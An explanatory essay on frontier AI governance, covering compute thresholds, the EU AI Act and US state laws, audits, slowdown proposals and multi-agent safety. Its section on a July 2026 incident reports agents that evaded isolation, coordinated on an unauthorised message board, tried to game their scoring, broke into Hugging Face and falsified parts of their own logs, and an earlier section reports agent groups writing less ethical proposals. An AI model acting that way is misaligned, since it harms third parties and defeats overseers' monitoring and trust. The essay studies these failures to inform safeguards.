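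The argument is weaker against a system that learns quickly after it leaves the data centre. New managers can learn on the job without records of thousands of earlier careers. Reed replies that AI researchers could not develop such a good learner without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. But a data centre already contains very different problems in mathematics, programming and games, and a method that learned quickly across all of them might also work elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system could discover such a method and turn narrow progress into broad progress, though nobody has yet shown that it can.

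A company also depends on the rest of society for money and hardware. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and this economic loop could drive acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. The economic loop would be slower, and people outside the company could interrupt it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If experiments have to grow with frontier models, the company will need new data centres, and customers and investors to pay for them.

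Reed suggests that AI companies may respond by taking over industries one at a time and running the businesses themselves. They would then no longer have to persuade other firms to share data. But their systems would still have to learn from customers, and could do so only as fast as customers buy things and change their minds.

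## What should be guarded if ability comes from scale?

If ability comes mainly from data and computing power, the most capable systems will appear first at the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs. The ability will be in those companies' models, and its growth will depend on their supply of chips. Governments could therefore guard the training runs, the finished models or the chips.

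### Where the danger would lie

The European Commission says only a handful of companies develop the most advanced class of models, and training a model at the bottom of that class costs tens of millions of euros. A small number of developers is easier to supervise, but each mistake matters more. If most businesses rely on three or four models, a flaw in one will appear everywhere that model runs.

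A model may also have dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company that trained it knows. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, not what it can do, so the company may find out only after training that the model can break into secure computers or help make a biological weapon. The company can start using the model at once, including for AI research, and may release it months later or never.

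*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to such dangers. It concentrates on misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. If ability comes from scale, one very capable model could be enough for either danger.

Owning the computing power also brings power over other people. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's main funder and cloud provider, and it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Altman returned, and board members resigned. Microsoft's money may have mattered as much as its computers, but a developer that depends on one company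 for both can't easily refuse that company.

### Drawing a line

Regulators can't examine every model closely, so they use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. These thresholds may cover some safe models and miss some dangerous ones.

Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The European Commission can also decide to place a model in this class regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The criteria, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

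The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Three states have passed their own laws for the most advanced models, known as frontier models, and these laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template. All three set the threshold for these models at 10²⁶ operations and place most of the duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

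| Law | Training compute | Timing | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | The Commission can add models below the line |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Enacted September 2025 | Officials must review the definitions every year |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours |
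| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers need a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The state laws count the compute used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. This matters because these later stages can now use as much compute as pretraining.

New York's law became weaker before it took effect. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a frontier one. The final definition leaves out distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. For a company with $500 million in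 annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

### What developers have to do

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it for dangerous abilities. The developer first decides which abilities would be dangerous and what result would count as a warning. Testers then try to get the model to show those abilities. If the model reaches the warning level, the developer adds protections, such as tighter security or limits on who can use it. A safety framework is a written plan for this process. Google DeepMind has one, and Dragan and colleagues say research into how attackers might cause harm helps set its warning levels.

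California made such plans compulsory for large developers, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

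The law sets no limit on acceptable risk. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly described a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency and set no particular standards for safety plans. A developer with a weak framework could therefore comply by publishing it and following it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

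Frameworks must also explain how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the parameters that training produces, and a thief who copies them gets the model's abilities without paying for the training. Dragan and colleagues add that direct access to the weights lets an attacker bypass the developer's safeguards. This protection does nothing for models whose developers publish the weights.

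California requires a transparency report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others, so a company that kept a model to itself would never have to publish one. The law partly closes this gap by requiring a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, and by requiring the developer to send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders would have to rely on officials to notice a problem.

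The gap may be wider in Europe. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If AI systems come to do most of the research that produces their successors, a model's most important use could take place before it reaches the market.

A developer can reduce the danger from internal use by having a second AI system monitor the first. Dragan and colleagues say the monitor should reject an action or pass it to someone for review when it isn't sure whether the action is safe. Monitoring is easier when the monitor understands what the first system is doing, but it may no longer understand as models improve.

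### Checking the developers

Illinois is the first state to require frontier AI developers to have an outsider check their compliance. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no similar requirement. A pre-signing version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes how the audits would work. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including passages the developer removed from its public documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

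These rules deal with a conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but doesn't have to run a new test of what the model can do. An audit could therefore reveal that a company had skipped some of its own tests, but might not reveal that the tests it did run were too easy.

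### What a training threshold misses

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token, on 15 trillion tokens. With the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training compute is

$$6\times10^{11}\times(1.5\times10^{13})=9\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is just under the EU line and about a tenth of the American one. The developer now runs 10,000 copies for 88 hours, the size and length of OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, together they write about 160 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes

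$$2\times10^{11}\times(1.6\times10^{11})\approx3\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 0.35% of the training compute. All these figures are assumptions, and they don't describe OpenAI's model. They also leave out the cost of rereading context, such as documents and messages from other agents. If each copy read ten new tokens for every one it wrote, the total would be closer to 4%.

The group's run doesn't count towards the threshold, because it isn't training. Even if the rule counted compute for both training and use, the run would make little difference, because the copies would have to work for nearly four months without a break before the combined total reached 10²⁵.

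The rule also doesn't measure how the copies are organised. Ten thousand copies answering unrelated emails could use as many operations as ten thousand working together on a cyberattack. If organisation adds a lot of ability, two developers with the same models and compute could pose very different dangers.

The gap would often be narrower than in this example, which counts only pretraining. Reinforcement learning that used as much compute would bring the model's total to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. The Commission could also add the model to the list by its own decision, but it would first have to learn that the model was unusually capable.

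### Why count training at all?

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can measure the model's abilities until it exists. California's law requires officials to consider in its yearly review whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

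Training compute is also still a good guide to how capable a model is. In the comparison of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues, it accounted for most of the performance of the best ones. Groups of weaker agents have not matched stronger models. On MoltBook, two million agents did worse on very hard questions than one good model, and OpenAI used a model of its own for the Navier–Stokes run, not thousands of small ones. If a powerful group needs powerful members, a rule that covers the strongest models also covers the most dangerous groups, at least indirectly.

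This defence is good for now but gets weaker each year the line stays where it is. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then in two years a model just under the EU line could match one that would need 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Distillation could bring similar abilities below the line even sooner. Lowering the line would catch such models, but also many harmless ones. California's first yearly review is due by 1 January 2027, but it can only produce recommendations to the legislature.

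Chips are easier to count than ideas because they are physical goods that only a few companies make. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had been shipped by then. But a count of sales doesn't show who uses the chips. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. Nvidia has begun to require some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Location checks would help to find smuggled chips but wouldn't show what a customer was running on them.

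### Slowing down

Tests and audits are of little use if nobody can stop a developer that fails them. Several proposals in Congress would allow that, though none had become law by early December 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
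- A draft from Anthropic would give the government less power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

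The first two depend on someone recognising an emergency in time. A general pause doesn't, but it would also stop harmless work. The ban also has a problem with its definition of superintelligence, whose criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secure systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. A system could do all three and still be far from superintelligent in the usual sense, which is outperforming large organisations at nearly everything. Those abilities might still be good reasons to restrict it.

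An agreed slowdown would spread the burden across AI companies. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer to stop. The companies could agree to limit the size of their largest training runs, or start no new ones for a fixed time, and let inspectors check their chips and electricity use. If the agreement didn't cover foreign developers too, it would mainly help them.

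Even a well-enforced limit on training would leave two ways to make progress. Researchers could keep improving algorithms, so that the same compute achieved more each year. Companies could also use the chips freed from training to run more copies of existing models. If groups of agents can do much that a single agent can't, a limit on training alone would lead companies to compete by building better groups of agents.

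The prospects in Congress are unclear. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but they will face a Republican White House that has opposed state legislation. When a Republican in Utah proposed a frontier AI bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold, the administration called it "unfixable" and it failed in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it could replace the Illinois audits with federal ones before Illinois holds its first. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement.

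### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another approach is to regulate any company that does enough advanced AI work, whether or not one of its models passes a threshold. A regulator would look at the whole business, including its security, internal use of models, experiments and the groups of agents it runs. The developer in the worked example could then have the same duties as its larger rivals, even though its model was under the threshold. The rule would still apply if a new method made large training runs less important.

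Under American state laws, a company's duties already depend partly on its revenue, but the laws cover only companies that train a large enough model. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company that spent billions on research and sold nothing would avoid most of the duties, however capable its models were. The framework behind Anthropic's draft would fix this by covering companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. It would still apply only to companies that train very large models.

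A rule based entirely on the company would miss a small team that had stolen or distilled a powerful model. It could also burden a large firm whose AI research presented little danger, unless regulators adjusted the duties to what the firm was doing. And when agents from many companies work together, there may be no single company responsible for what the group can do. Still, the company is a sensible target if the main worry is a few rich developers with secret models, because those developers are easy to identify.

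### Who should be in charge?

O'Sullivan doubts that this effort addresses the right problem. He thinks warnings about a future superintelligence draw attention away from harm that companies and governments already do with AI. His examples include software that directs warehouse workers' every movement, and the trauma suffered by people who view violent material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He also thinks the warnings help the companies that issue them present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to build the technology.

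The state laws support part of his criticism. They cover single incidents with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so they would not cover software that unfairly dismissed thousands of workers. Anthropic's draft also fits his suspicion of the companies, since it would override some state laws on the risks of Anthropic's own products.

But lawmakers can address more than one danger. The members of Congress who want safety rules for frontier models have also proposed help for workers and limits on data centres' use of energy and water. O'Sullivan gives many examples of neglect, but he doesn't show that people would have paid more attention to these problems if nobody had talked about superintelligence. Since then, AI agents have attacked real companies, which makes it harder to treat loss of control as purely hypothetical.

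Some of O'Sullivan's own proposals resemble the safeguards he criticises. He suggests that developers could have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. The larger disagreement is about ownership, because the same companies would still control the same chips even if every threshold, test and audit worked. He suggests that the public or cooperatives could own important computing resources instead, and that citizens' assemblies could have real authority over controversial uses of AI. Public ownership would make private companies less powerful, but a government that owned the largest data centres would also need independent checks.

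## What should be guarded if ability arises in groups?

Thresholds, audits and pauses apply to a developer or its models. If a dangerous ability came from many agents working together, each agent might still pass its own tests, and the group might not belong to any one company. Safeguards would have to cover how agents communicate, what they may do together and who is responsible for the result.

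### General ability without a general agent

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but achieve it together. In one example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A divides up the job, B searches for market news and company filings, C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. None of the four could have written the report alone, so the ability belongs to the group.

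The example is weaker than it looks because the agents differ mainly in the tools their developers gave them. A single agent with all the tools might produce the whole report, though not as well.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents would stay specialised for economic reasons. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so a business that only needs to process invoices will choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Developers would then build many specialised models, along with software that sends each task to the right one. General ability could emerge from thousands of purchasing decisions without anyone planning it.

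This argument applies to ordinary work, but a customer with a very hard problem may still pay for the best single model. The hypothesis also relies on individual models having large gaps in their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. With models this capable, a network has fewer gaps to fill, although it could still do more than any of its members.

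People may fill some of the gaps. The first version of the paper lists legal standing, trusted relationships and a physical body as things they could supply, perhaps without knowing what the whole system was doing. A group of agents might, for example, pay someone to sign a lease. In the revised version, Tomašev and colleagues accept that including people could make the hypothesis trivial, since people and AI together can already do so much. They still count a group that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and people do only narrow tasks.

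A patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date. Its abilities might grow slowly as agents joined, or jump when someone introduced a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that regularly solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. Someone would need to see the whole network to do this.

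### How groups fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may come into conflict, even if each one serves its owner faithfully, because the owners want different things. And agents may collude when people need them to compete. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without exchanging any messages that a regulator could have found.

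Mistakes can also spread. Suppose that each agent that makes a mistake causes, on average, *r* other agents to make one. If *r* is below 1, the expected number of mistakes that follow from a single error, including the original, is

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If each mistake causes an average of *r* further mistakes by other agents, one original error leads to an average total of 2 mistakes when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* is above 1, mistakes can keep multiplying until there are no more agents to affect or someone intervenes. Testing one agent shows how often the original error happens, but it can't measure *r*, which depends on which agents rely on one another and how similar they are. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with too much in common may all fail together.

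When a group of agents causes harm, it may be impossible to say who is responsible. Suppose agent C misreads a figure in the financial report, agent D doesn't check it, and a client loses money. If the agents have different developers and owners, each developer or owner can blame another, and none has a strong reason to prevent the next mistake. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

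People could also lose influence without any accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, even if no system is hostile. Employers and governments might each have good reasons to replace some people with AI, but together their decisions could leave people with little control over society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which AI takes over so much work that many people can't afford basic necessities.

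*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption. This is a serious gap, because mass unemployment could deprive AI companies of the customers, investors and public consent they depend on. A backlash might therefore slow the process, but it might come too late.

### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved group

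In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a group. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups of agents running the same model.

In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The groups had managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another. Each of these tasks came from a real case in which an American agency had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The most popular articles tended to be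 false, and treating more patients cost more.

On average, the groups did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. On a proposal for selling painkillers, single agents scored 5.16 and groups 3.42. Human raters found the same gap in a sample of 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written each one.

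The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents that worked on a small part of the problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. And when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, whereas a refusal by an agent working alone would have ended the job.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results don't show how often groups misbehave in ordinary work. The researchers also don't claim that every model has this problem. But the groups misbehaved without anyone trying to corrupt them, and simple forms of review did not eliminate the problem.

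### The Hugging Face incident

In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents while testing its models' cybersecurity skills. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. Over about five days, the agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

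Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to make the scoring program accept a false success, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to get past, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

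Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. But it says this is hard to establish without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident, believes the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If he is right, the incident shows that a group can do real damage without a hostile goal.

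### Did the model, the group or the company fail?

The main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI used only for internal research, had already learned to misbehave. Cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and some of the cheating had earned rewards. An agent had also reached the internet without permission in May.

The group made matters worse because agents adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, but it continued after another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack joined in. Most of them had already been looking for ways to cheat, so this figure may not hold for all agents. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the others carried on without them, as in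 Shen and colleagues' consultancy.

OpenAI already had a safeguard that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. For example, in late May one team saw an agent using a message board, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July didn't realise what was happening.

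All three failed, but the case against OpenAI is the clearest because it trained the model, was responsible for keeping the agents apart and decided which tests to monitor. Researchers could find out how much the group added by giving the same model the same tasks without letting the agents communicate. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

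The incident is only partial evidence for the patchwork hypothesis. The agents were mostly copies of one very capable model and ran on one company's computers. Rules that cover everything a developer does, including its internal tests, could have applied to all of them. If the agents had belonged to hundreds of different owners, no single company could have monitored them or shut them down.

### Four layers of defence

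Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards, because they expect each one to miss some dangers:

| Layer | Examples | Who would have to act | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled environments, verified owners, automatic halts | Companies that run platforms for agents | Similar rules in financial markets; the full design is only a proposal |
| Baseline agent safety | Safety tests that an agent must pass before it joins | Developers and independent certifiers | Developers already test individual models |
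| Monitoring | Automatic alerts, human overseers, investigations | Platforms, developers and outside experts | OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July incident |
| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Governments, courts and insurers | Long experience with human companies, little with groups of agents |

If four layers of safeguards each miss one danger in ten, and they fail independently, only one danger in 10,000 will get past all four. But if one danger in 100 has a cause that defeats every layer, about one in 100 will get through. In the Hugging Face incident, one company was responsible for the model, the isolation and the monitoring, so a single bad decision could weaken several safeguards at once.

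In the proposed market, every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking a risky job, it would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved dangerously. It would also pay for costs it imposed on others, for example by filling a shared database with text that was 95% redundant. If activity rose suspiciously fast, automatic halts would slow or stop it, as a stock exchange suspends trading in a crash. This could lower *r*, the number of further mistakes that each mistake causes. But safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers could tell them apart and would pay more for safety.

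Individual agents would still have to meet basic standards. An authorised person should be able to stop an agent, along with any work it has passed to other agents. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Both changes address what went wrong in July, but the consultancy experiment shows why passing tests alone is not enough.

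Monitoring would cover the group as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues want some warning thresholds kept secret, because agents could learn to stay just below the ones they could see. They also want independent overseers with the power to intervene. METR's inquiry provided some of this oversight. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But OpenAI agreed to only seven questions and could remove confidential information from the report. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should look for root causes in training, and that this could take weeks or months.

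A court can hold a company liable without deciding which employee was at fault, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating groups of agents in a similar way. This would be fairly simple for a group with one owner, but for a loose network, lawmakers would first have to decide who belonged to it. Insurers could also charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, though they have few past losses on which to base prices.

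A central authority that enforced all these rules would itself be a target, because a company, a government or a group of agents that gained control of it could turn off the safeguards or use them against others.

### When isolation and human checks get in the way

Complete isolation is safest, but agents that can't affect anything outside their environment are of little use. A group of agents that designs drugs has to order chemicals and receive laboratory results, and every such connection is a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They prefer an environment with a few connections that people control and monitor, and suggest starting with narrow uses. OpenAI's agents were in roughly this kind of environment. They needed to install software, and they came to use the service that let them do so as a message board.

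How much isolation is justified depends on the work. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for higher-risk sectors may first need testing in a sealed environment, while agents for low-risk sectors may not. It also describes unplanned agent economies with open boundaries as the default, so isolation will require a deliberate choice.

Human approval has a similar problem. The agents in the July incident posted about ten messages and files a minute. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 583 hours, or about 73 eight-hour days, to read them all. Even METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A company whose staff approved every action would also be slower than its competitors.

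People could instead review only the most important actions, such as payments or access to outside systems, and let software pause the rest when something looked wrong. OpenAI has moved in this direction, and its staff should now pause any activity that sets off a most-severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is still a long time for fast agents, and OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. False alarms would then interrupt useful work, but this is usually less harmful than a real attack.

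Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group may still be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can see what agents send to one another but can't easily see what happens inside a model. The incident partly supports this, since investigators could read the messages and learn how the group had organised itself. But nobody was watching the channel the agents were using, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

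### Institutions for agents

Evans and colleagues propose what they call institutional alignment. They compare the usual way of training AI on people's feedback to a parent correcting a child, and think this method can't work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on courts, markets and public offices, with rules about what each role may do, rather than on everyone being good. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for agents, in which AI systems with different values check one another and people hold some of the roles. For instance, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the government's own risk assessments are constitutional.

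Governments would have to build or buy these systems, give them legal authority and protect their independence. People have long divided power this way, but doing so with AI systems is still largely a proposal. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also proposes a separation of powers for economies of agents and argues that making each agent safe doesn't guarantee a safe group.

The evidence so far suggests that roles and rules are not enough. Shen and colleagues' software teams had project managers and required programmers to get another agent's approval for their work, but the teams still did worse on ethics than single agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face developed their own rules for vetoing plans and deciding who was in charge of a task, which helped them organise the attack. Evans and colleagues could reply that these agents all had the same goal, whereas their proposal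 depends on checkers with different goals. Researchers could test this by repeating the consultancy experiment with a reviewer that had separate instructions, gained nothing from the client's profits and could block a proposal.

Even an independent checker may fail if one agent is far more capable than the rest. That agent might mislead every reviewer, and adding reviewers would help little if they all missed the same trick. A weaker checker can still be useful when checking is easier than doing the work, as with formal proofs. It can also withhold money and access until the stronger agent explains itself, much as company boards control experts who know more than they do. Such oversight works less well for a long-term plan whose flaws may not appear for years.

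Tomašev and colleagues would limit how much power and compute any agent or group could acquire. These limits would help keep the members roughly equal, but a better training method could make one model much stronger without extra compute. Institutions for agents would therefore still need early information about the strongest models, which tests and reporting rules for developers provide.

### Governing AI behind the frontier

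RAND advises policymakers to look beyond the few companies with the most advanced models. It warns that AI systems are spreading faster than any government can track. Many use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. RAND thinks governments will need different methods for these systems, because rules for a handful of laboratories can't reach them all.

A compute threshold does little here because many of these models are well below it. Developers also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of the models in the July incident. Anyone with enough computers could then run a similar group without OpenAI's monitoring.

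Governments could instead regulate how people use agents. They could require banks that let agents move money to identify the agents' owners and keep records, whichever model the agents run on. Cloud companies could watch for very large groups of agents that behave suspiciously, though they would need to protect customers' privacy. These rules would miss people who run agents on their own computers. They could also burden small businesses whose agents only arrange meetings, so the duties should depend on what an agent can do.

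Much of RAND's concern is about the slower changes that come as AI spreads into decisions, communication and politics. Because no single model or company causes these changes, they are hard to regulate and easy to overlook.

### Preparing society to cope

Some failures will get past every safeguard, so Hammond and colleagues include greater social resilience among the aims of AI governance. A resilient society can limit the damage and recover. Hospitals, banks and power companies could keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a time and avoid depending on a single model for everything. These precautions cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so governments may have to require them in essential services.

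The July incident provides some evidence that potential victims need their own defences. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until the next day. If Hugging Face had relied on the developer to notice, the attack could have lasted longer.

It is harder to become resilient to a gradual loss of influence, because there may be no emergency to respond to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research, international coordination, regulation and major social changes. Governments have experience supporting people who lose their jobs, but not when employers no longer need most people's work. Welfare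 payments could keep people out of poverty, but they would also need enough political power to change how governments and companies use AI.
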